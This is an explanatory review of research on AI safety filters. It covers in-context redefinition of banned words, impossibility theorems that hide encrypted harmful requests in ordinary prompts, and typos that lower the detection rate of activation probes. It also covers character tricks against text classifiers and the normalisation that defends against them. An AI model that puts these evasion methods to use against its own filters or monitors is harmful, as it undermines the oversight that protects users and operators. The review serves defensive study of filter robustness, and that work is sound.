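The scoring raises further doubts. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so it might have repeated its own misreadings of the rewritten requests when judging. An answer to an original request counted if it was unsafe, while an answer to a rewritten one also had to be practical for the original purpose. The extra condition should, if anything, have lowered the rate for rewritten requests, but the judge also had different instructions for them.

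*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) shows how much a scoring rule can matter. On one set of prompts, the unsafe rate was 97% under the benchmark's own rule, about 45% under StrongREJECT's and about 12% under the rule from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. Golchin and Wetter used the same five-point scale of harm before and after, so a change of rule is unlikely to explain most of the roughly 80-point rise they found.

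Both authors work at Labelbox, a company that supplies human data labelling and through which Souly and colleagues hired their human raters. The company could benefit from a finding that existing datasets are inadequate, which is a reason to want independent replication, especially of the rewriting experiment. The duplicate counts are easier to trust because anyone can repeat them on the public datasets.

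Even with these doubts, a low unsafe rate on AdvBench is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same requests when they are worded differently. Golchin and Wetter think commercial safety training probably depends on similar cues, because rewriting based on public datasets worked on models from many developers. They didn't examine the developers' private training data, though, so the extent of this dependence is less certain.

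Separate filters can also learn shortcuts from their datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal features, and checked which features remained useful when the researchers left one dataset out of training. In a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of the 50 most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, compared with 44% in one based on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on how much usefulness a feature must lose to count as a shortcut. Such a filter can score well on familiar datasets partly by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

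## Words redefined in the conversation and the limits of filtering

A user can give a word a meaning during a conversation that no word list or training set contains. If a customer tells the pizzeria's assistant "let Q mean pineapple" and later asks for a Q pizza, the second message contains neither the banned word nor any other word that safety training could have tied to refusal. The model can still understand the request because language models learn to infer a symbol's meaning from earlier text.

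### How a model looks up Q

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the new meaning of Q can exist only in the model's activations. If the conversation defines several symbols, the model also has to track which meaning belongs to which symbol (researchers call this binding).

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where each lives. They proposed that the model adds the same internal tag, a "binding ID", to its activations for a name and the matching country, and answers a question about Alice by finding the country with her tag. By the same account, Q and "pineapple" would share a tag.

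To test this, the researchers estimated the tags in a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and swapped those of the two countries, leaving the text unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the two people fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. When the researchers also swapped the tags on the names, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Making random changes instead had almost no effect on accuracy.

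Later studies found that models also locate a pair by its position in the text, but this works poorly in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups of items in the text, position alone explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers about the middle of the list. The models also used the item in the question to find its partner, and followed a direct pointer to the answer. A single definition of Q is therefore easier for a model to handle than a long glossary.

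Models can also learn to follow chains of definitions. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on short programs that set variables equal to numbers or to other variables. At first it answered at random, then it tended to use the earliest assignments, and eventually it followed chains of up to four steps while ignoring irrelevant ones. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy from transformers trained on algebra problems in which the symbols changed meaning from one problem to the next. Both groups trained networks specially for these tasks, so their results, unlike Feng and Steinhardt's, show what the architecture can learn rather than what ordinary language models do.

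### Replacing an existing meaning

Q has little meaning of its own, but the new definition of an ordinary word must override its existing meaning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that examples in the text could reorganise a model's internal representations of words, but that strong existing relations, such as the order of the weekdays, remained dominant.

A stated rule seems to work better than examples, at least in large models. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the days of the week was a scrambled one. They measured how closely the arrangement of the days in the activations matched each order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the match was 0.87 with the scrambled order and −0.03 with the usual one. When they replaced the activations for one day with those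 for another, the model answered with the day that followed the replacement day in the scrambled order, so it was evidently using this arrangement. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the usual order remained stronger, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't form the scrambled order at all.

This experiment changed the order of the days, not what their names refer to, so it is only indirect evidence about substitute words defined in a conversation. It suggests that a small guard model might keep a word's usual meaning where a large model adopts the new one. Where researchers look in the text also matters, because the activations still reflected the usual order at the name of the day and reflected the new order only by the end of the sentence.

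Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that harmless words could take on the meanings of harmful words inside models without triggering the refusal those meanings normally would.

### Why correcting the spelling doesn't help

Unlike "pinaepple", "Q" keeps none of the original word's letters for a spelling corrector to work with. Turning "Q" into "pineapple" takes nine edits (one replacement and eight insertions), the same number as for any other nine-letter word without a q. In a request for a Q pizza, the context suggests a topping but doesn't show which one, since ham and mushrooms fit as well as pineapple.

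Only the definition connects the substitute to the banned word. The pizzeria's rule would block "Let Q mean pineapple" because that message contains the banned word. But the customer who described a spiky tropical fruit avoided the word even in the definition.

A filter could record definitions and replace each redefined word with its meaning before checking a message. This is easy when the definition is explicit, as in "let Q mean pineapple". But people can also define a word through description or comparison, and a program that recognises all such definitions needs much of the model's ability to understand language.

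### Checking programs and codes

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that some of these difficulties will remain no matter how good filters become. They describe a filter as a function that passes every permitted text unchanged and replaces every other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. A keyword rule defines "permitted" by whether certain strings are present, which a program can always check. Their two main results concern filters that define "permitted" by what the text means.

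The first result uses Rice's theorem, a standard limit on what computers can decide. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly, for any program, whether it would ever print a pineapple recipe. Given any program A, one could write a program B that runs A without showing its output and prints the recipe if A finishes. Running the checker on B would then determine whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, so the checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the argument to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

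Language models accept programs and other step-by-step instructions as input, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can judge all such inputs correctly by their meaning. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept texts of limited length. A useful filter also doesn't have to decide every case. It could reject any program it can't verify within a minute, though it would then produce more false positives. "Let Q mean pineapple" is a simple instruction, and a filter that can interpret it can work out the result in one step.

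Their second result covers text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. The filter has no information about which codes the recipient can read.

To see how the proof works, suppose the assistant can write only two texts, "add pineapple", which is forbidden, and "add Q", which is allowed. A customer who knows a code that swaps "pineapple" and "Q" can read "add Q" as the forbidden instruction. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to block "add Q" too, which leaves the assistant unable to write anything. The same argument works with more texts, because for any allowed text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. The filter must therefore allow everything or block everything.

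This depends on treating every text that might be a coded message as one. If a filter receives the instruction "let Q mean pineapple", it has the code, and one of the theorem's assumptions no longer holds. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only outputs. For inputs, they rely on the argument from Rice's theorem.

People also can't use every code in the proof in practice. A code that turns a pineapple recipe into a weather report would have to specify which report stands for which recipe, and a customer who could write that code would already have the recipe. Someone who doesn't know the answer needs a general rule, such as encrypting the whole answer or replacing one word. Encryption usually produces gibberish, which an output filter could block, though it would also block some harmless encoded text. Replacing one word leaves the answer readable, so an output filter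 that can interpret recipes may identify the fruit from instructions to cut off its leafy crown and remove the core.

Glukhov and colleagues mention one filter that would avoid the problem by allowing only texts from an approved list. A pizzeria assistant limited to fifty approved recipes can't reveal any others, but it can't answer many questions either. Even when a filter classifies each answer correctly, a user can combine permitted answers from separate conversations into something it would have blocked. The researchers therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by limiting access and monitoring users.

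### A filter that is faster than the model

Companies usually want a filter to cost much less to run than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can't work for every possible model, provided that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists. In the proof, the filter can learn by sending the model prompts and observing the answers, but it can't see the model's weights. It also has to let ordinary harmless prompts through, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.

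The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve. Ron Rivest and others proposed the version used here in 1996. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

For a tiny example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the two primes can instead multiply 6 by 10, one less than each prime, to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, and keep the remainder, 4. The solution is then 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle *n* has hundreds of digits, and cryptographers assume that nobody without the primes can avoid the long series of squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the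 one before.

In the proof, the puzzle's solution is the key to an encrypted harmful request. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A second program hides these bits in a harmless prompt. A program that writes varied prompts normally chooses at random between possible words, but this one uses the bits to choose. The result looks like an ordinary prompt because the program produces each possible prompt about as often as one that chooses at random.

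The model in the proof is built to reverse these steps. It works out the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that is much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If the filter could still tell these prompts from harmless ones, it could also tell the encrypted request from random bits, which the assumption rules out. A careful reader of the whole conversation can find the definition of Q, but these prompts contain no definition.

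Ordinary chatbots don't search a user's choice of words for encrypted requests, so somebody would have to build or train a model to do this. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses can still matter. They give the example of a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The theorem is a good warning for anyone filtering a model they don't trust, but weaker evidence about a company filtering a model it trained itself.

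The theorem doesn't apply to a prompt filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues prove three related results that cover slower filters under further conditions. In the table, a polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the usual theoretical standard for a practical program. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

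| What the filter checks | Special condition | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model is built to decode hidden requests | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | The model and the malicious user share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompts | The model has a public key and a matching secret key | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
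| Outputs | The harm is computationally hard to recognise | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient filters, including some slower than the model |

In the second and third rows, the filter fails because it lacks a secret that the model has. A filter with access to the model's internals might find that secret. The last row concerns harm that isn't apparent from the text, such as the hard-to-foresee consequences of a business plan. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as in a pineapple recipe written in plain English.

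Rewording each prompt before it reaches the model would disturb the hidden bits. But Ball and colleagues show that harmful requests can survive rewording if text can carry a hidden mark that withstands the same kinds of edits. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems support this conclusion if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model, but not if it means a low rate of misuse.

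### New findings in cryptography

All of these results rest on unproven assumptions, except for one version of the shared-key result, and several cryptographic assumptions came into doubt in late 2026. The puzzle in the main proof would fail if someone found a fast way to factor *n* into its two primes, because the filter could then use the same shortcut as the puzzle's creator. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor *n* quickly.

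On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms, so the statement doesn't settle whether the puzzle is affected. They said the findings leave intact the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles that use a version of "learning with errors", a problem about grids of points called lattices that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. In November 2026, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for some lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms apply to lattices with a special algebraic structure and only at sizes far larger than those in use. Goldwasser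 (2026) adds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the algorithms don't weaken systems based on lattices without such structure. Goldwasser, who is one of Ball's co-authors and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, was writing about cryptography in general, not the filtering theorem.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 has less bearing on the theorem. The hypothesis set a lower limit on the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is faster than that limit but still far slower than polynomial time. Ball and colleagues don't rely on the hypothesis, and a filter has no obvious way to use the algorithm to solve their puzzles.

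Even a complete break of the puzzle would make little difference to the pizzeria, because using Q for pineapple involves no cryptography.

### What the theorems mean for ordinary filters

These worst-case results concern whether a filter can be right every time, so they can't be used to estimate how often real users get past one. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 harmful requests are in plain language and the other ten are hidden in a way that no fast filter can detect. A filter that catches all 990 has a false negative rate of 1%, which is consistent with the theorem of Ball and colleagues. Whether 1% is good enough depends on what people can do with the answers to the other ten requests.

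The theorems also don't show that a small guard model must miss a definition like "let Q mean pineapple". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found binding in models with only 2 billion parameters, and following one definition doesn't require a long computation. The guard needs the whole conversation as input. It may still miss the definition if its training examples contained no redefined words, but its developers can add such examples.

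A redefined familiar word may be harder for a small guard to process, judging by David and Fomin's results with weekdays. If so, a larger guard, or a filter that uses the main model's own computation, should have an advantage. Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't rule out either, since it covers only filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals.

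## Ordinary typos and detectors that read a model's internal state

A filter can read the activations that the main model computes as it processes a message, as well as the text itself. It can then use any information they contain about what a misspelled or redefined word means. Researchers call a small classifier that reads activations a probe.

### What a probe reads

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

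score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, developers run labelled messages through the model, save the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until malicious messages score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The operator then chooses a threshold and flags every message that scores above it.

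In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the model has eight billion. The model already computes its activations to answer, so running the probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

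### Why spelling might not matter

A probe usually reads a middle or late layer, and by then the model may have repaired a misspelled word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that normally form a single token and either split them into several tokens or added a typo. They checked whether the activation at the word's last token was closer to the original word than to any other in the model's vocabulary. At the best layer of Llama2-7B, it was for more than 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. The model seems to repair typos less reliably than unusual splits, though it may still work out the word's meaning after processing the words that follow.

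Language models don't seem to have separate components for correcting typos. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons, the units inside a layer, that responded more strongly to typos than to correct text. Switching off the top 0.5% of them in a small Gemma model lowered its accuracy at identifying words from misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. But accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently help the model read ordinary text too.

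If the model repaired the typo completely, a probe would get the same activation from "pinaepple" as from "pineapple". A partial repair may be enough for the model to answer correctly but still leave the activation outside the range covered by the probe's training data.

### How far a typo moves an activation

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this for the kind of mistakes people make when typing in a hurry. They cite an estimate that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors.

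The researchers took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the typo kept almost the same length but turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer. The researchers used only typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so the turn doesn't come from splitting the word into more tokens.

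A typo that turns an activation of length *R* through an angle θ moves it a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2), which is 0.73*R* for 43 degrees and 0.94*R* for 56 degrees. Whether this affects a linear probe depends on the direction of the movement. The total inside the formula changes by *w* · (*x*′ − *x*), where *x*′ is the activation after the typo, and this is zero if the movement is at right angles to *w*.

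The effect fades quickly over the following tokens. After about ten tokens, it was below 15% of its original size at all four layers tested in Llama and at the deepest layer tested in the other two models. Each later token has its own activation and takes only some of its information from the misspelled token, so the correct words in between presumably dilute the error. In Llama, a neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the activation at the end by only 4.7 degrees.

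When an error is in the last word or the final punctuation, little or no text follows in which its effect could fade. Replacing a closing question mark with a full stop turned the final activation by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a more unusual character turned it by 26.4 degrees. When the researchers asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it suggested that they meant France and answered Paris, but the final activation had turned by 44.2 degrees, more than the average difference of 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts.

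### What typos did to detection

Many probes read only the last position of the user's message, because by then the model has processed everything before it. This makes them vulnerable to typos near the end of the message.

David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with correctly spelled text and then tested it on messages with typos. The 168,440 texts came from 29 public datasets, and about a third were malicious, some asking for harmful help and others trying to override the model's instructions. The researchers ran five rounds, each time training on four fifths of the texts and testing on the rest. The typos were neighbouring-key slips, wrong capitals and changes to the final punctuation. Each altered message had about three, mostly near the end.

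At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious messages without typos and 85.4% with them. Among 10,000 malicious messages, typos would raise the number missed from 260 to 1,460.

Resetting the threshold doesn't solve this. The 85.4% figure is already based on a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless messages with typos. With a threshold that flags 5% of them, the probe caught only 96.7% of the malicious ones. An operator would therefore have to accept more than five times as many false positives to get back to 97.4%.

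The median change in a malicious message's score was about zero, but for one in twenty the score fell by 0.49 or more. These large drops barely show up in AUC, a common summary measure that gives the chance that a randomly chosen malicious message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network at the same position, typos lowered the network's performance by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the probe. The typos had apparently made the information the probe needed harder to extract at that position, even for a more powerful classifier.

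### Reading more than one position

A probe can instead combine activations from many positions (pooling). It can take a plain average, or an average with learned weights that favour the most informative positions (attention pooling). Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which has several sets of learned weights and takes the highest score that any token gets from each set. They wanted a probe that would detect a short harmful passage in a long document, where a plain average would dilute the passage's signal.

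David and colleagues compared these designs on inputs with typos near the end and on inputs with a typo in every second word, which is a stress test rather than a model of normal typing. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Lost with typos near the end | Lost with typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
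| Last position only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 positions | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain average of the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention pooling over the whole message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over the whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

All the probes that read the whole message performed well despite errors near the end. When errors appeared throughout, performance dropped more for the probe that used a plain average than for the one that read only the last position.

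Suppose the pizzeria's probe gives each of the 20 tokens in a request for a pineapple recipe a score of 2, and flags any message whose average is above 1. If a typo changes a token's score to −2, one typo lowers the average to 1.8, and the probe still flags the message. Ten typos lower it to 0, and the message gets through. A probe that uses the highest token score instead of the average would flag the message in both cases. But it would also flag a harmless message if a single token had a misleadingly high score, which a typo can cause.

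Attention pooling has a similar advantage because it can give the damaged positions less weight. Neither design can recover information that typos have removed from every position, which may be why both still lost almost 4 points.

### Training on typos and reading a little later

Switching to a pooling probe means replacing a detector that may already be in use. David and colleagues also tried two ways to improve a probe that reads a single position.

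The researchers first retrained the detector on messages with random combinations of up to four kinds of error near the end. This recovered most of the loss, but detection was still 3.7 points lower with typos than without. Developers who use this method also have to guess which errors users will make.

The other remedy relies on a typo's effect fading over the tokens that follow it. The software adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that text, so even a typo in the message's last word is about 30 tokens away. The software then discards the model's calculations for the added text and continues from the end of the user's message, so the model's answer doesn't change. After the researchers retrained the probe for this position, typos lowered its score by only 0.6 points.

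| Single-position probe | Detection without typos | Detection with typos | Misses per 10,000 without typos | Misses per 10,000 with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 260 | 1,460 |
| Trained on typos | 97.5% | 93.8% | 246 | 616 |
| With the fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 74 | 135 |

The suffix also improved detection of correctly spelled messages, probably because the final activation varied less for reasons unrelated to the user's intent. It added less than 4 milliseconds when the model handled one request at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it handled 32 together. For misspelled messages, David and colleagues report detection results with the suffix only when the errors are near the end. Reading the activation later may help less when errors occur throughout the message, because the model then has few correct words from which to recover the meaning.

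The suffix in this experiment was neutral. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later tested different wordings on correctly spelled messages from datasets that the probe hadn't seen in training. A suffix that asked the model to classify the message raised AUC by up to about 4 points compared with no suffix. The gain was small in Qwen, where the probe was already close to its maximum. In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the act of classifying seems to matter more than the categories. Naming the real categories did help somewhat at strict thresholds.

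Developers can also try to make the model's activations less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that splitting the same text into different tokens can weaken the refusal signal that a probe reads, and that training a model to respond consistently across different splits preserves the signal.

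### What typos did to refusals

Typos might also change whether the model refuses, since refusal depends on directions in the same activations. David and colleagues gave all three models 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts in three versions, one spelled correctly, one with typos near the end, and one with a typo in every second word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the answers.

The models interpreted the misspelled request as intended in 94.6% of the pairs. With typos near the end, 82% to 96% of the answers were substantively the same as without the typos, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. A typo in every second word lowered this to between 50% and 76%, so heavy misspelling often changed the answer even though the model had understood the question.

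In 27 of the 294 pairs with harmful requests (9.2%), the response changed between refusal and compliance, with 12 changing towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so the result is no evidence that typos make models more compliant overall. However, most of the changes towards compliance came with a typo in every second word. In the only example the researchers print of such a change, Llama declined to help and then gave general background on the subject, so these changes don't always produce dangerous help.

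Some of the 27 changes may not have been caused by typos. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each harmful prompt five times on four models, with settings that make a model choose the most likely token at each step. Between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts still received different labels, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. These figures can't be subtracted from the 9.2%, because five runs and three possible labels (refusal, partial answer and compliance) give more opportunities for a change than one pair of answers. But without repeated runs of the same text, it's unclear how many of the 27 changes the typos caused.

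The effect of small changes also depends on what the user asks for. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that rewordings with the same meaning changed more than 20% of refusals by GPT-4-series models for some kinds of harmful text, but none for executable malware. An average over all harmful requests can hide these differences.

### Unfamiliar text is a larger problem

In the main detection test, the probe had seen other messages from the same 29 datasets during training. David and colleagues also trained it on 28 datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. In this second test, average detection at a 1% false positive rate was only 38.9% without typos and 35.4% with typos near the end, across the seven datasets with both harmless and malicious messages.

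In some datasets the probe detected almost nothing even without typos, so its detection rate could not fall much. The smaller loss therefore doesn't mean that typos matter less on unfamiliar text. In the two datasets where the probe did best, it detected 82.4% and 93.5% of the malicious messages, and typos lowered those rates by 11.2 and 8.1 points.

The fixed suffix raised average detection on unfamiliar datasets to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the suffix. Detection with typos was still higher than without the suffix. The suffix gave near-complete protection against typos only on familiar data.

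Part of the reason is probably the dataset shortcuts that *When Benchmarks Lie* found in such classifiers. Of the 18 datasets in that study, six contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could identify a text's source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy, and for those eleven datasets the source determines the label. AUC for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training.

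Probes can also learn trigger words and habits of phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless versions, the probes flagged at most about 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Each probe was trained on only one malicious and one harmless dataset, so it probably relied on such cues more than a probe with broader training would. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) found that a probe for high-stakes conversations had similar problems with style. It gave false alarms for legal language and missed cases written in a bland, procedural tone.

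The size of the typo effect is also uncertain for other models. David and colleagues measured how activations turned in three models but tested the probes only on Llama-3.1-8B, and always at a single layer. They and Max Fomin, who wrote *When Benchmarks Lie*, all work for Zenity, a security company, so much of the evidence comes from one group with a commercial interest in AI security. David and colleagues have published their code, so others can more easily repeat the tests on larger models.

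Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost much less than running Flash on every message. If a typo moves a malicious message's score from near 1 to the middle of the range, such a system will send the message to the language model, which can probably read the misspelled word. But if the typo moves the score close to 0, the system will treat the message as harmless without sending it to the language model.

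## Correcting misspelled text and training classifiers on it

A company that rents a model or buys its filter from another firm usually can't get the main model's activations, which a probe needs, so it has to rely on a word list or a guard model that reads only text. In *The TokenBreak Attack* (2025), Evans, Schulz and Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer showed that small spelling changes can make some text classifiers miss content that the target model still understands. An operator can correct the text before the filter reads it, train the guard model on altered text, or flag any text that looks altered, though each of these can cause false alarms.

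### Restoring text to a standard form

Text normalisation converts different ways of writing a word into one standard form. The pizzeria could then keep the single entry "pineapple" on its list and still catch many altered versions. The table shows four common steps, each with an example of harmless text that a careless implementation would damage.

| Step | Altered word | After the step | Harmless text at risk |
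|---|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alike characters | "pineapple" with its "a" taken from the Cyrillic alphabet | "pineapple" | Words from languages that use those characters |
| Join letters separated by spaces | "p i n e a p p l e" | "pineapple" | School grades written as "A B C" |
| Shorten runs of repeated letters | "pineappppple" | "pineapple" | "dessert", which can become "desert" |
| Turn digits back into letters | "p1neapple" | "pineapple" | "vitamin B1" |

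The first step is necessary because computers store the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as different characters, although most fonts draw them identically. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), part of the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a conversion that replaces stylistic variants with plain characters. For example, it turns the joined "fi" of printed books into two letters. The document warns that programs must not apply this conversion blindly to arbitrary text, because it can change the meaning. It turns 2⁵ into 25, for instance. The conversion also leaves the Cyrillic "a" unchanged, because that is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one.

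Another standard from the Unicode Consortium covers look-alikes from different alphabets. A program first separates accents from their letters and removes invisible characters. It then replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group and separates any new accents. Two words match if their converted forms are the same. The digit 1 and the letter "l" belong to the same group, so the converted forms are useful only for comparison. The filter therefore has to convert the words on its own list the same way.

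This method can match words it shouldn't, as the standard acknowledges. The Unicode Consortium treats the dotted and dotless "i" as equivalent, but in Turkish they are separate letters. A Turkish filter that listed "kir" (dirt) would also match "kır" (countryside). Removing invisible characters can change the meaning of Persian words, because one of these characters controls how letters join. Without it, a word meaning "a letter" (correspondence) becomes one meaning "names of".

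Repeated letters are hard to correct because correct spellings contain them too. If the program reduces every run to a single letter, "pineapple" becomes "pineaple", so the list has to contain that form, and "dessert" becomes indistinguishable from "desert". If it instead shortens runs of three or more letters to two, it leaves "dessert" alone but misses "piineapple". Digits are also ambiguous because a 1 can stand for "i" or "l", so a word with three 1s has eight possible readings.

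An operator can limit the damage from bad corrections by giving the corrected text only to the filter and the original to the model. A bad correction may then cause the filter to misclassify the text, but it won't change the question the model answers.

### How near is a near match?

None of these steps repairs "pinaepple", which consists of ordinary letters in the wrong order. Fuzzy matching accepts any word within a set number of edits of a listed word, so it can catch "pinaepple" with a limit of one edit.

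The same limit is too loose for short words. "Comb" and "tomb" are each one letter from "bomb", so a rule that allowed one edit would block questions about hair combs and Egyptian tombs. A rule that allowed two edits would also match "lamb" and block questions about how to cook it.

"Bomb" has 233 different single-edit misspellings, counted as in the earlier examples, and few of them are real words. The operator could exempt those few by checking each match against a dictionary, but the filter would then miss typos that produce real words, which are common. The operator could also allow more edits in longer words. A rule that allowed one edit only in words of at least eight letters would catch "pinaepple" without flagging "comb" or "tomb", but it would miss every misspelling of "bomb".

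A corrector that considers the surrounding words can do better, since a sentence about hair makes "comb" the likely reading. Spelling correction doesn't help with a defined substitute such as "lantern", because the word is already spelled correctly.

### Correction in front of a Polish classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested text correction with a guard model instead of a word list. Their classifier, built at the Polish company Billennium, has 124 million parameters and sorts text into five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Before classifying text, their software applied the four steps from the pineapple table but left web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

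Vocabulary matters a good deal in this task. On the researchers' main test of 520 harmful Polish prompts, a much simpler program that only counted words and short runs of letters had an average F1 score of 0.462, close to the classifier's 0.496. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

The researchers altered the 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's decisions changed. The classifier made five decisions per prompt, one for each category, so each alteration gave 2,600 decisions.

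| Alteration | Decisions changed, no correction | Decisions changed, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits used as letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing Polish accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Correction worked much less well on the heavy combination, perhaps because one alteration can keep another from being detected and reversed. The researchers chose not to restore missing accents because different words can look the same without them, and the classifier already worked well on unaccented text.

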